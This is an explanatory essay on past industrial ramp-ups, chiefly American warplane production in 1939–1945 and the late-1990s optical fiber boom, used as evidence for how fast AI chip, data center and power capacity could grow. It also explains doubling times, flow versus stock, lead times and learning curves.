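# Historical industrial ramp-ups as a guide to how fast AI compute can grow

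## Ramp-up rates and the parts of AI compute

AI runs on specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the power plants that supply the electricity. AI forecasters often want to know how fast this equipment could multiply if buyers would pay almost anything for it. Past industrial ramp-ups offer some evidence. A ramp-up is a period in which an industry expands its output or capacity much faster than before, often after a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in what buyers want and will pay for). The best-documented cases include American warplanes after 1939, optical fiber, gas turbines, solar panels and the AI data centers now under construction.

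For AI, the quantity to measure is compute capacity, the total processing power of AI chips that are installed, powered and usable. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, after the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, converts other chips to this unit by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is low-precision and common in AI work. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and software, and it works better for training models than for running them.

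### Growth rates

The yearly multiplier is this year's quantity divided by last year's, so 1.4x means the quantity grew by 40%. Because growth compounds, three years at 1.4x make a quantity 2.7 times as large, while three years at 2.8x make it 22 times as large.

Doubling time is the time a quantity needs to double at its current growth rate. At a steady yearly multiplier m, a quantity grows by a factor of m^(t/12) in t months. Setting that factor equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

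doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly multiplier)

A quantity that grows 2x a year doubles every 12 months. At 2.8x a year it doubles about every 8 months, and at 1.4x about every 25 months. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so a nine-month doubling time means growth of about 2.5x a year.

Some studies instead report an acceleration, which is the yearly growth multiplier after a shock divided by the multiplier before it. This is easy to misread as a growth rate. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looked at sudden surges in military and industrial production and concluded that demand shocks sped up growth by roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. In the Second World War, American tank output went from growing 2.57x a year to 4.47x, an acceleration of 1.7, while Soviet tank output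 went from 1.32x to 1.91x, an acceleration of 1.4. Despite these similar accelerations, American output after the shock was doubling about every 6 months and Soviet output about every 13.

### Flow and stock

Flow is what an industry produces or adds in a year, and stock is everything installed and still working. The two can grow at very different rates, as the example in the table shows. In the left half, a factory makes one unit every year; in the right half, its output doubles every year. Both halves assume that nothing wears out.

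| Year | Flat output | Stock | Stock growth | Doubling output | Stock | Stock growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 3 | 200% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 50% | 4 | 7 | 133% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 33% | 8 | 15 | 114% |

Even with flat output, the stock doubles in the second year and grows by half in the third. If output doubles every year, the stock at first grows faster than production, but its growth then slows toward the same 100% a year. Retirement limits the stock when output is flat. If each unit works for five years, the stock stops growing after year five, because each new unit only replaces an old one.

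AI chips are still early in their ramp-up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute stock grew about 3x in 2025 and that newly installed compute grew 2.7x. It adds that the stock could keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. Warplane production is a flow, so the comparable AI figure is the 2.7x growth in newly installed compute. Comparing annual aircraft output with the 3x growth in the stock makes AI's ramp-up look faster than it was.

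The number of chips sold also exceeds the number in operation. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that date; if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The industry is growing so fast that a one-quarter delay reduces the usable total by a fifth.

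### Lead time

Lead time is the time from the decision to build, or an order, to usable output. It determines when extra output can begin, however fast output grows afterwards. Denain and Rivière imagine a huge jump in demand for robots at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, so by the end of 2030 they would have had only about two years of full-speed production.

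Epoch AI has estimated the lead time for each step in expanding AI compute. The middle column gives the size of an AI company's compute investment at which each step becomes the main constraint, not the price of the step itself.

| Step | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
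| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Together, these steps add roughly a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in compute. The numbers are best guesses, and individual projects vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion campus, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, looks likely to take four or five years. The start and end of lead time are also imprecisely defined. For a chip factory, Epoch AI measures it from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay to somewhere between the first chips, many of which may be faulty, and production at full capacity.

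### From chip factory to power plant

An AI chip begins in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. ASML of the Netherlands makes much of the printing equipment, which takes about 12 to 18 months to arrive. TSMC of Taiwan makes roughly 90% of the most advanced wafers. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

A logic die needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that hold a model's data and deliver it to the die at great speed. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then joins the die and the memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), they sit side by side on a thin silicon layer whose wiring is far denser than ordinary packaging allows. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die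 about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, by which time the memory has to be on hand.

The finished chip goes into a server, together with ordinary processors and networking gear. The servers go into a building with cooling and power-conversion equipment. Transformers and substations connect the building to the grid, and a power plant generates the electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists Colossus as having 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts of power capacity as of March 2025, or about 1,500 watts per chip. The chips themselves are rated at 700 watts, so more than half of the capacity served everything else.

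AI compute requires all of these inputs, and none can replace another. The input whose supply grows most slowly therefore limits total output. In 2026 that has mainly been high-bandwidth memory. A country could double its power plants and gain no AI compute if memory makers had nothing left to sell.

### More units and better units

Compute capacity grows when companies install more chips and when each new chip is more powerful, and the two effects multiply. In an invented example, a chip designer ships 100,000 chips in one year and 150,000 the next. Each new chip has 1.6 times the processing power of an old one, takes up the same area of wafer and draws 1.2 times the electricity. Wafer use then grows 1.5x, power demand 1.8x and shipped processing power 2.4x. At those rates, shipped processing power doubles every nine and a half months, while wafer use takes more than twenty months to double.

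The real numbers are similar. Pilz and colleagues collected data on some 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Between 2019 and 2025, the processing power of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, with 1.6x coming from more chips and 1.6x from better ones. Their power needs grew 2.0x a year, and processing power per watt improved 1.34x. (The product of the last two is nearer 2.7x than 2.5x because the researchers fitted each trend separately.) The split between more chips and better ones can shift substantially over short periods. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but their combined processing power doubled because the mix moved to more powerful models.

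The 1.6x for better chips probably overstates the gain across the industry, because owners of record-breaking systems buy the newest chips. Pilz and colleagues cite a general trend of only 1.38x a year at the same 16-bit precision. Their data also cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

Better chips can loosen the limit on wafers or power while tightening the limit on memory. Nvidia's B300 has more processing power than the older H200, but each chip also needs about twice as much high-bandwidth memory, 288 gigabytes compared with 141.

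### What makes a past case informative

Past ramp-ups differ from AI, and from each other, in ways that change what their growth rates are worth as evidence.

A measured growth rate depends on the unit counted. A count of aircraft treats a fighter and a four-engined bomber as equal. Dollars are a worse measure in a shortage, because prices rise along with quantities. The rental price of AI chips, for example, rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. The growth rate also depends on what the category includes. Denain and Rivière put the growth of world production of first-person-view drones, small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, at only 1.32x a year after the war in Ukraine raised demand. Yet they also describe production climbing from artisan workshops to more than two million drones a year, which sounds far faster. The worldwide rate is probably lower because the starting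 count included many drones that had nothing to do with the war.

Starting size can distort a growth rate even more. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with output doubling every eight years. Denain and Rivière give the humanoid trend little weight because output can grow from a few hundred units to a few thousand without large factories or deep supply chains, and because most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so rapid growth in an industry that started near zero is weak evidence about how soon AI compute will double again.

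Ramp-up rates may also depend on who pays. A government at war can redirect whole industries without waiting for a return. Epoch AI argues that private investors will tend to expand compute in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the revenue before deciding on the next step, since a failed thousandfold bet would be ruinous. This suggests that wartime rates should exceed commercial ones. However, Denain and Rivière point out that a machine that could do much of the world's manual work might be worth more to its buyers than anything in their historical table, which would give manufacturers more reason to clear each obstacle. The same could be true of AI compute, but no past case establishes this.

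Conversion, the use of existing factories or supplies for a new product, explains some of the fastest starts. American car plants switched to making military vehicles in the Second World War. More recently, Ford converted a plant in Louisville from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, whereas a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more. Once an industry has converted all the factories it can, further growth depends on how fast it can build new ones. AI chip production can still grow somewhat by diverting logic wafers from other products, because the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of the advanced supply in 2025 and can outbid phone makers for more. There is almost no memory or packaging left to divert, because Epoch AI found that the same four firms already took over 90% of the supply.

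Finally, ramp-ups differ in how long they last. Wartime production rose for years and then collapsed when the orders stopped. AI's fastest growth was briefer. The processing power added each quarter grew at roughly 6x a year in 2023 and has since grown at about 2.5x a year, by Epoch AI's measure. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x multiplies quarterly additions by about 38, whereas extrapolating the 2023 rate over all three years would have predicted a 216-fold increase.

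## American aircraft production, 1939–1945

At the start of 1939, the American aircraft industry was small and still built planes largely by hand. Five years later, it was delivering almost 9,000 military planes a month. This ramp-up is unusually well documented because the government bought nearly all of the output and counted it every month.

### Output year by year

The United States built 2,141 aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to a commonly quoted count. The official figures, in the *Aircraft and Equipment* part of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest of the war, start in January 1940 and cover only military planes.

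| Year | Commonly quoted count | Growth | Official military count | Growth | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8x | 6,028 | – | 23 | – |
| 1941 | 26,277 | 4.3x | 19,445 | 3.2x | 81 | 3.5x |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 1.8x | 47,675 | 2.5x | 276 | 3.4x |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8x | 85,433 | 1.8x | 654 | 2.4x |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1x | 95,272 | 1.1x | 961 | 1.5x |

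The commonly quoted figures and the official series agree to within about 1% in every year they both cover except 1941, when they differ by 6,832 aircraft. The commonly quoted figure for 1941 probably includes civilian planes, while the figures for the years around it do not. If so, output grew 3.2x in 1941, not 4.3x, and 2.5x in 1942. The 2.8x growth for 1940 cannot be checked against the official series, which has no figure for 1939.

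Smaller differences depend on what each compiler counted. The official tables record factory acceptances, and *World War 2 Production* defines an acceptance as the point when the buyer's representative at the factory took legal title to the plane. The tables also include experimental planes and planes the United States paid Canadian factories to build. Counting only the planes whose procurement the Army oversaw lowers the 1942 total from 47,675 to 41,092 but barely changes that year's growth, which is 2.6x instead of 2.5x.

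The mix of planes matters more. Trainers fell from 45% of planes accepted in 1940 to 8% in 1944, while the largest bombers rose from 1% to 17%. The average airframe (roughly, the plane without its engines and equipment) weighed about 3,800 pounds in 1940 and 10,100 in 1944. Output therefore grew 16-fold by count (2.0x a year) over those four years, but 42-fold by weight (2.5x a year). Weight is the better guide to how much manufacturing the industry did. Measuring by weight also changes the shape of the ramp-up, because by that measure output grew almost as fast in 1942 as in 1941.

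Monthly acceptances peaked at 9,086 in March 1944 and had fallen to 6,585 by December. The factories had not reached a physical limit. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of Craven and Cate's official history of the Army Air Forces (1955), the country could have made more munitions in 1944 than it did, but the armed forces did not need them. The 1.1x growth that year is therefore weak evidence of how fast the industry could have grown.

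### Orders and idle capacity before Pearl Harbor

Much of the early demand came from abroad. The Army Air Corps, the forerunner of the Army Air Forces, launched a program for 5,500 planes in the spring of 1939, but *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official history, describes no further decisive step toward rearmament in the eight months between the German attacks on Poland and France. Britain and France had ordered more than 1,500 American planes by September 1939, and they ordered about 6,000 more in April and May 1940. They also paid for factory extensions that roughly quadrupled American capacity to build aircraft engines. The official historians judge that this money brought the peak of American production forward by as much as a year.

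In May 1940, with France collapsing, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. Most plants were running little more than one shift a day, so output could rise a long way before any new factory opened. Air Corps planners thought the existing plants could make 15,000 military planes a year, about two and a half times what they delivered in 1940. The official historians suspect that this estimate was too high, because military planes are usually much heavier than the civilian planes that had filled part of the factories. The idle capacity explains part of the 3.2x growth in 1941. It also helped that nearly half of that year's planes were trainers, which are easier to build than bombers.

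Contracts lagged behind funding. In June 1940 Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33 of them. Manufacturers worried even more about overbuilding. The country was not yet at war, and tax law made them deduct the cost of a new factory over 16 to 20 years, while the emergency might end long before then. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let companies write off emergency factories over five years.

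Many companies and banks still declined to invest, so the government invested instead. Its Defense Plant Corporation typically paid for a factory and leased it to a manufacturer to run. Between 1940 and 1945 the government supplied 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

### Factory lead times and Willow Run

The new factories came too late to explain the growth of 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, none of the new combat plane plants authorized after June 1940 had delivered a plane. On average, a new assembly plant produced its first acceptable plane 18 months after construction began and reached full operation after 31 months. A new engine plant took 23 months, though experts had expected engines to take longer. Expanding an operating plant took about 21 months. Partly for this reason, twelve enlarged prewar plants produced more than half of all airframe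 weight between 1940 and 1944.

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known example of the delay. In late 1940, Ford was to make 100 sets of parts a month for the B-24, a four-engined bomber that other companies would assemble. In 1941, planners roughly tripled the plant's size and raised the target to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers a month.

Ford broke ground on Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and delivered its first complete bomber in September 1942. It delivered only 24 bombers that year. In 1943 it delivered 1,291, or about 108 a month, roughly half the target. In September 1943 the Army Air Forces' procurement staff were so worried about the schedule that they suggested the government take over the plant's management. Monthly output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, more than three years after groundbreaking. By then Willow Run was the most productive aircraft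 plant in the country, and in 1944 it accounted for almost 10% of national airframe output by weight.

Ford was trying to mass-produce a large bomber by car-industry methods, which was new, and the official historians attribute part of the delay to causes outside the company's control. But slow starts were common. In December 1942 the new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20% of capacity or less. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants had grown 4.6-fold in the two years to January 1943, and much of it was not yet producing at the planned rate. Many of the planes made in 1943 and 1944 therefore came from factory space that the government had decided to build in 1940 and 1941.

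Some of the money was lost. Higgins Aircraft's plant in New Orleans, for example, cost more than $23 million and produced two cargo planes before the war ended.

### Car makers, subcontractors and extra shifts

Eleven aircraft companies that existed before the war built 77% of the planes, according to Air Force Magazine's *Who Built the Airplanes?* (2009), though popular accounts often give the car industry most of the credit. Car makers contributed more to engines, of which they built well over half, and to parts and subassemblies. Ford and one division of General Motors were the only car makers to assemble complete planes on a large scale.

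The car companies also started late. In 1941 the industry's deliveries of aircraft engines and parts were worth less than 5% of its car and truck output. Car sales were booming, and no company would give up its place in the market by converting its plants unless all its rivals did the same. The companies also maintained that only 10–15% of their machine tools would be useful for making munitions. The government forced them to convert by halting production of passenger cars and light trucks after 31 January 1942. By June about 66% of the industry's machine tools were being used for war work.

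Converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about as long as building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took as long as constructing the building. The official historians conclude that conversion was usually quicker across all types of plant, but Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet all built new factories for their aircraft engines. The car industry's engineers, managers and experience of mass production probably helped the aircraft program more than its buildings did.

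Licensing designs and subcontracting work also raised output. Douglas and Vega built Boeing's B-17 bomber under license, and Pratt & Whitney licensed its engines to several car makers. Subcontractors produced about 30% of airframe weight. Established suppliers often resisted sharing because they feared training future competitors. Hamilton Standard, for example, told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its monopoly on hydraulic propellers. Officials frequently had to press such firms to accept new producers.

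Plants could also run longer hours. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) compared the hours aircraft plants worked with the hours they would have worked if fully staffed around the clock. In the median airframe plant, this ratio peaked at 52% at the end of 1942, compared with a typical peacetime level of about 35%. The extra shifts thus increased the use of existing buildings by about half, but a plant could make that gain only once.

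### Shortages and the allocation of materials

The shortage moved from one input to another as the program grew. In May 1940 the Air Corps expected engines to be the main bottleneck. Engine makers raised their output of combat horsepower by more than 2,800% between 1940 and 1944, largely in new plants. A shortage of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, delayed nearly every factory at first. These tools were the largest single item in the plant program, yet officials noticed surpluses as early as 1942, and by mid-1943 these were substantial.

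Labor was scarce as well. Employment in airframe plants rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943, so most of the wartime workforce had never built a plane. Air Force/Space Digest's *Airpower Lessons of World War II* (1965) listed skilled people alongside facilities and tools as things the industry lacked at the start. The government froze wages at their March 1942 level and approved raises mainly where plants faced serious labor shortages. It also tried to steer orders toward towns with workers to spare.

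Metals were a harder problem because civilian industry needed them too. In 1939 the car industry used 18% of the country's steel and almost 10% of its aluminum, the main material of airframes. In May 1941 the government announced a 20% cut in car production for the model year beginning that August. Until then, car makers stockpiled steel and built as many cars as they could, because the government would calculate the cut from the previous year's output. By late August the government and the industry had agreed on a 43% cut, mainly to save materials.

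At first officials rationed materials by priority. Each order carried a rating, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. The ratings did not limit the total amount of metal buyers could order, and the armed services gave high ratings to more orders than suppliers could fill. A high rating therefore no longer guaranteed delivery, and firms had reason to hoard.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which took effect in 1943, allocated steel, copper and aluminum by quantity. The War Production Board estimated the coming supply of each metal and divided it among the Army, the Navy and other claimants. Each claimant divided its share among its main contractors, who passed portions on to their subcontractors. A factory without an allotment could not order the metal, whatever its priority rating. The plan forced the services to fit their programs to the supply, which made it less likely that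 one plant would use scarce metal for airframes while another lacked the metal to make engines. It did not itself increase the supply of aluminum.

### Learning curves and plants under pressure

Between 1940 and 1944 airframe output grew 42-fold by weight, while the floor space of airframe plants grew only about eightfold. Fuller use of the plants and more subcontracting explain some of the gap. Workers and managers also became better at building planes.

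The engineer Theodore P. Wright had described this effect in 1936, four years before he joined the government's aircraft program. The learning curve that he proposed relates the labor in each plane to the number of planes built so far:

hours for the Nth plane = hours for the first plane × N^(−b)

Every doubling of cumulative output lowers the hours per plane by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, the figure usually associated with Wright's work, b is about 0.32 and the thousandth plane takes about 11% as many hours as the first.

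Plants that had built more planes tended to need fewer hours for each one. This does not prove that experience was the cause, because the government had good reason to give more orders to plants that were already efficient. Ilzetzki finds that production lines that accumulated more output were already more productive in the twelve months beforehand, so the government probably did favor efficient plants. A simple learning curve therefore overstates how much experience raised productivity.

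His study uses monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces, covering 61 plants, 83 aircraft models and 204 production lines (one model at one plant). Each plant reported the floor space in use and the worker-hours that went into the last plane it delivered that month, including work on subassemblies. Ilzetzki uses these figures to calculate output per hour and total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined.

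To isolate the effect of demand, Ilzetzki needed an instrument, a variable that changed a plant's orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. He used the output of the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters, at all the other plants in the same month. He argues that military strategy determined the balance between types. In August 1943, for instance, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent on a raid against Schweinfurt, beyond the range of its fighters. The losses entrenched the view that bombers needed fighter escorts, which increased orders for fighters regardless of any particular plant's efficiency.

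A 1% increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year, and total factor productivity by a similar amount. Plants that were using their capital more intensively than the median at the start of the war gained 60% more in output per hour than the others and about twice as much in total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that already runs several shifts can add little output by running longer, so it benefits more from better production methods. When demand rose, the heavily used plants outsourced more work and limited absenteeism better than other plants did. Ilzetzki also found what he calls suggestive evidence that they were more likely to switch from handwork to production lines. He later published the study in the *American Economic Review* with the same main conclusions.

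Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate the benefit of experience from that of larger-scale production, because the two rose together. The busiest plants were also not a random sample, although the result holds when he accounts for their age. The method compares plants within the same month, so it leaves out anything that affected all of them at once, such as a national aluminum shortage.

Taken at face value, the effect implies that doubling demand raises output per hour by about 26%, so a plant would still need about 1.6 times as many worker-hours to double its output. The industry's totals are consistent with this. Over the period Ilzetzki charts, which starts in January 1942, hours worked and floor space both grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of planes grew by a factor of about 3.5. Higher productivity contributed considerably, but most of the growth came from more workers and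 more factory space.

### The cost to the rest of manufacturing

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that mobilization made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that the sector's total factor productivity fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, about 11% in total. It was still falling at the end of the war, and in 1948, after the economy had returned to peacetime production, it remained about 9% below its 1941 level.

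Field blames shortages and the sudden change in what factories had to make. Firms dropped products they knew how to make and struggled with new ones, and much of what they learned was useless after the war. In a passage quoted in a book review on Bunk, he says that historians have concentrated on the eventual recoveries in productivity and neglected the losses, including the plants that stood idle while scarce materials sat in other firms' stockpiles. Field had already argued in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018) that mass-producing ships and aircraft did little for the postwar economy, because the country never again needed that mix of goods.

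Opinion on this is divided. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls Field's attack on wartime "production miracles" persuasive, but Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, names the economist Robert Gordon as a continuing skeptic. Field accepts that productivity is hard to measure while the mix of output is changing so quickly, so he gives most weight to comparing 1941 with 1948.

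Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because Ilzetzki compares how fast different aircraft plants improved, while Field looks at manufacturing as a whole. Aircraft makers had priority for metal, machines and workers, and could become more efficient while firms elsewhere lost time to shortages. A fast ramp-up in one industry may therefore lower productivity in others, and that industry's own figures would not show the loss.

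Rubber is Field's clearest example of a shortage. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of the natural rubber that the United States imported, and the country had practically no source of its own. Field's *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* argues that the shortage reduced both productivity and military strength. It lists three ways the country could have prepared: stockpiling, growing guayule (a desert shrub that contains rubber) and making synthetic rubber. After the cutoff the government financed a synthetic rubber industry that had barely existed before the war, and by 1944 it was producing hundreds of thousands of tons a year. Because the industry started near zero, its growth rate is less informative than the time it took, which was about two years in an emergency and with public money.

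### The fastest years and the role of government powers

By weight, aircraft output grew fastest in 1941, at 3.5x, doubling in less than seven months. Annual growth stayed above 3x for two years and above 2x for three. Epoch AI's figure for growth in newly installed AI compute in 2025, 2.7x, is within that range, although better chips account for part of the increase.

Output grew fastest in 1941, before the government used its strongest powers. Car makers were still selling cars, and the Controlled Materials Plan did not yet exist. Foreign orders, idle plants and public investment had already more than tripled output. Compulsion mattered more in 1942 and 1943, once manufacturers had used up most of the spare capacity. The ban on new cars overcame each company's reluctance to convert before its rivals, and central allocation directed metal to the programs that needed it most. Nobody can say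 exactly how much growth these measures added, because demand and factory space were also rising.

The government's willingness to pay for factories that might soon stand empty probably mattered at least as much. This required no power of command, and private investors could in principle have done the same, but in 1940 most would not, even with a full order book and a tax break.

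## Optical fiber and the telecom boom, 1996–2002

In the late 1990s, private investors were much less cautious than they had been in 1940, and they paid for far more optical fiber than anyone was using. Optical fiber consists of strands of glass, about as thin as a hair, that carry data as pulses of light. American companies quickly laid it across the country without any wartime orders, then nearly stopped buying it even though data traffic was still growing fast.

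### New carriers and borrowed money

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition while new technology was changing what a network could carry. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and argues that both can be understood only in light of these two changes.

New carriers, companies that transport calls and data, had begun to appear before the Act. The number of firms that described themselves to regulators as long-distance carriers rose from 321 in 1993 to 453 in 1995 and 569 in 1997. Fiber ownership changed more dramatically. AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom owned nearly three-quarters of the long-distance fiber in 1996 but only 30% in 1999, according to Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America expected to reach 11 million*. By then new national carriers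 and utilities owned 45%.

Many of the newcomers borrowed to lay their cable (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Carriers also helped pay for construction by selling one another long-term rights to use spare strands. Between January 1998 and June 1999, they transferred such rights on more than 64,000 miles of cable routes. Some of the demand for fiber therefore came from other carriers betting on the same future traffic.

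The Federal Communications Commission (1996) estimated that long-distance carriers added only about 8% to their fiber in 1995, just before the boom. *Identity Crisis* (Dunay, 2000) reported that they built 50,000 kilometers of routes in 1998 and 80,000 in 1999, and planned 95,000 for 2000. Annual construction therefore grew 60% in 1999 and would have grown about 20% in 2000, far less than wartime aircraft output in its fastest years. *Cutting the cord* (Carbone, 2006) found that telecom employment rose more slowly still, by 36% between January 1996 and March 2001.

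### Digging trenches and adding wavelengths

Laying cable was slow and expensive. A carrier had to obtain rights of way (permission to cross the land), dig trenches and bury the cable. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) put the cost of building such networks at $1 million a mile or more. In Washington, D.C., companies dug up the same streets so often that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching, as Gerena recounts. To avoid digging twice, carriers buried more fiber strands than they needed, and often several empty conduits.

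Raising the capacity of a strand already in the ground was much quicker because it required no digging. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends several colors of light through one strand at once, each carrying its own stream of data. The carrier installs optics and amplifiers that typically have room for 8 to 40 colors, then adds as few as one transmitter at a time as traffic grows, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Around 1995, the conventional view was that eight colors per strand would be enough for the foreseeable future, as Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) recall in *Growth of the Internet*.

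Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T Labs during the boom, writes in *What caused the telecom crash* that American long-distance carriers increased their fiber miles (which count every strand separately) fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, he writes, better multiplexing raised the capacity of each strand about 100-fold. Together, these changes increased the carriers' potential capacity about 500-fold.

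Fiber miles grew about 1.5x per year, capacity per strand 3.2x, and total capacity 4.7x. The total is potential capacity, since it assumes the newest equipment on every strand, and carriers had bought only a small part of that equipment. But they could add the rest quickly, so a modest expansion of fiber greatly increased how much traffic the network could soon carry.

### Sold-out factories

For about two years, fiber makers could not meet demand. They had slowed their expansion plans during an earlier period of excess capacity, and then demand jumped. Carriers and other buyers worldwide deployed 63.3 million kilometers of fiber in 1999, up 38% from 45.9 million in 1998, according to Lightwave's *Exploding market in 1999 creates worldwide fiber shortage*. Customers with supply contracts, who were used to deliveries in three or four weeks, waited up to twelve. Those without contracts could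 wait well over a year, according to an analyst at an industry conference covered in Lightwave's *The fiber line forms to the right*. Optical components were also scarce. Lightwave's *Demand for optical components* reports that the equipment maker Alcatel complained of longer lead times from its suppliers even as its sales of multiplexing and related equipment quadrupled in a year.

According to Mack and Sarkar's *Impact of the ongoing fiber shortage* (2001), fiber production grew 40% in 1999 and by more in 2000, compared with a historical average of 20–30%. For 1999 that is an acceleration of only 1.1 to 1.2, below the range Denain and Rivière found in their most comparable surges. The industry was already growing quickly, and its new plants had not yet opened.

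Manufacturers invested about $2.6 billion in expansion. During 2000, analysts expected this to raise world capacity from 77 million fiber-kilometers in 1999 to 131 million in 2001. By December, the consulting firm KMI expected 152 million, nearly twice the 1999 level (*Optical-Fiber-Making Capacity Almost Doubling*, 2000). KMI forecast 2001 demand of just over 111 million kilometers of cabled fiber. Even if this optimistic forecast proved right, manufacturers would soon have more capacity than they needed.

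Corning, the largest of them, sold 40% more fiber in 2000 than in 1999. It expected 20% growth in 2001 and had already sold everything it could make, according to Lightwave's *Corning says 2001 fiber growth about half last year's rate*.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The carriers' plans depended on a forecast of traffic. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce stated in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", or growing about 12.5x a year. In *off-topic*, a 2010 message to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko traced the figure through a white paper by the software company Inktomi to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. UUNET ran the largest internet backbone, or long-distance network, and belonged to WorldCom, which sold the capacity that such growth would require.

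Others repeated the claim for years. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote that data traffic in 1999 was doubling every 90 days. James Crowe, head of the new carrier Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that fiber supply could not meet demand because traffic was doubling every three or four months.

The claim had once been roughly true. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the American internet backbone and measured its traffic well. The backbone carried about 16 terabytes (trillions of bytes) in December 1994, and Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American backbones carried about 1,500 in December 1996, so traffic doubled every 3.7 months. Growth then returned to the yearly doubling of the early 1990s. Odlyzko reports in *Bytes and bits* (2002) that traffic reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month by the end of 2000 and 40,000 to 70,000 a year later. From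 the end of 1996 to the end of 2001, traffic therefore grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year.

Simple arithmetic rules out the faster rate. Doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculates in *Internet growth* that, even spread over a generous 500 million users, this traffic would have required each user to receive about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000.

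Traffic on two academic networks did not fill new capacity at once, contrary to the other popular belief of the boom. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its link to the United States and announced brisk use of the extra capacity. Coffman and Odlyzko checked JANET's own statistics and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, traffic grew a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Tripling that link's capacity when it was badly congested caused only a brief spurt in traffic.

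Odlyzko's estimates are approximate. Few commercial carriers published their traffic, so much of the evidence after 1994 is circumstantial, and he uses "doubling" for anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. Other estimates were higher. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 3x a year, and Larry Roberts, who helped design the internet's forerunner, put it at 4x. Odlyzko disputes Roberts's figure in *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic*.

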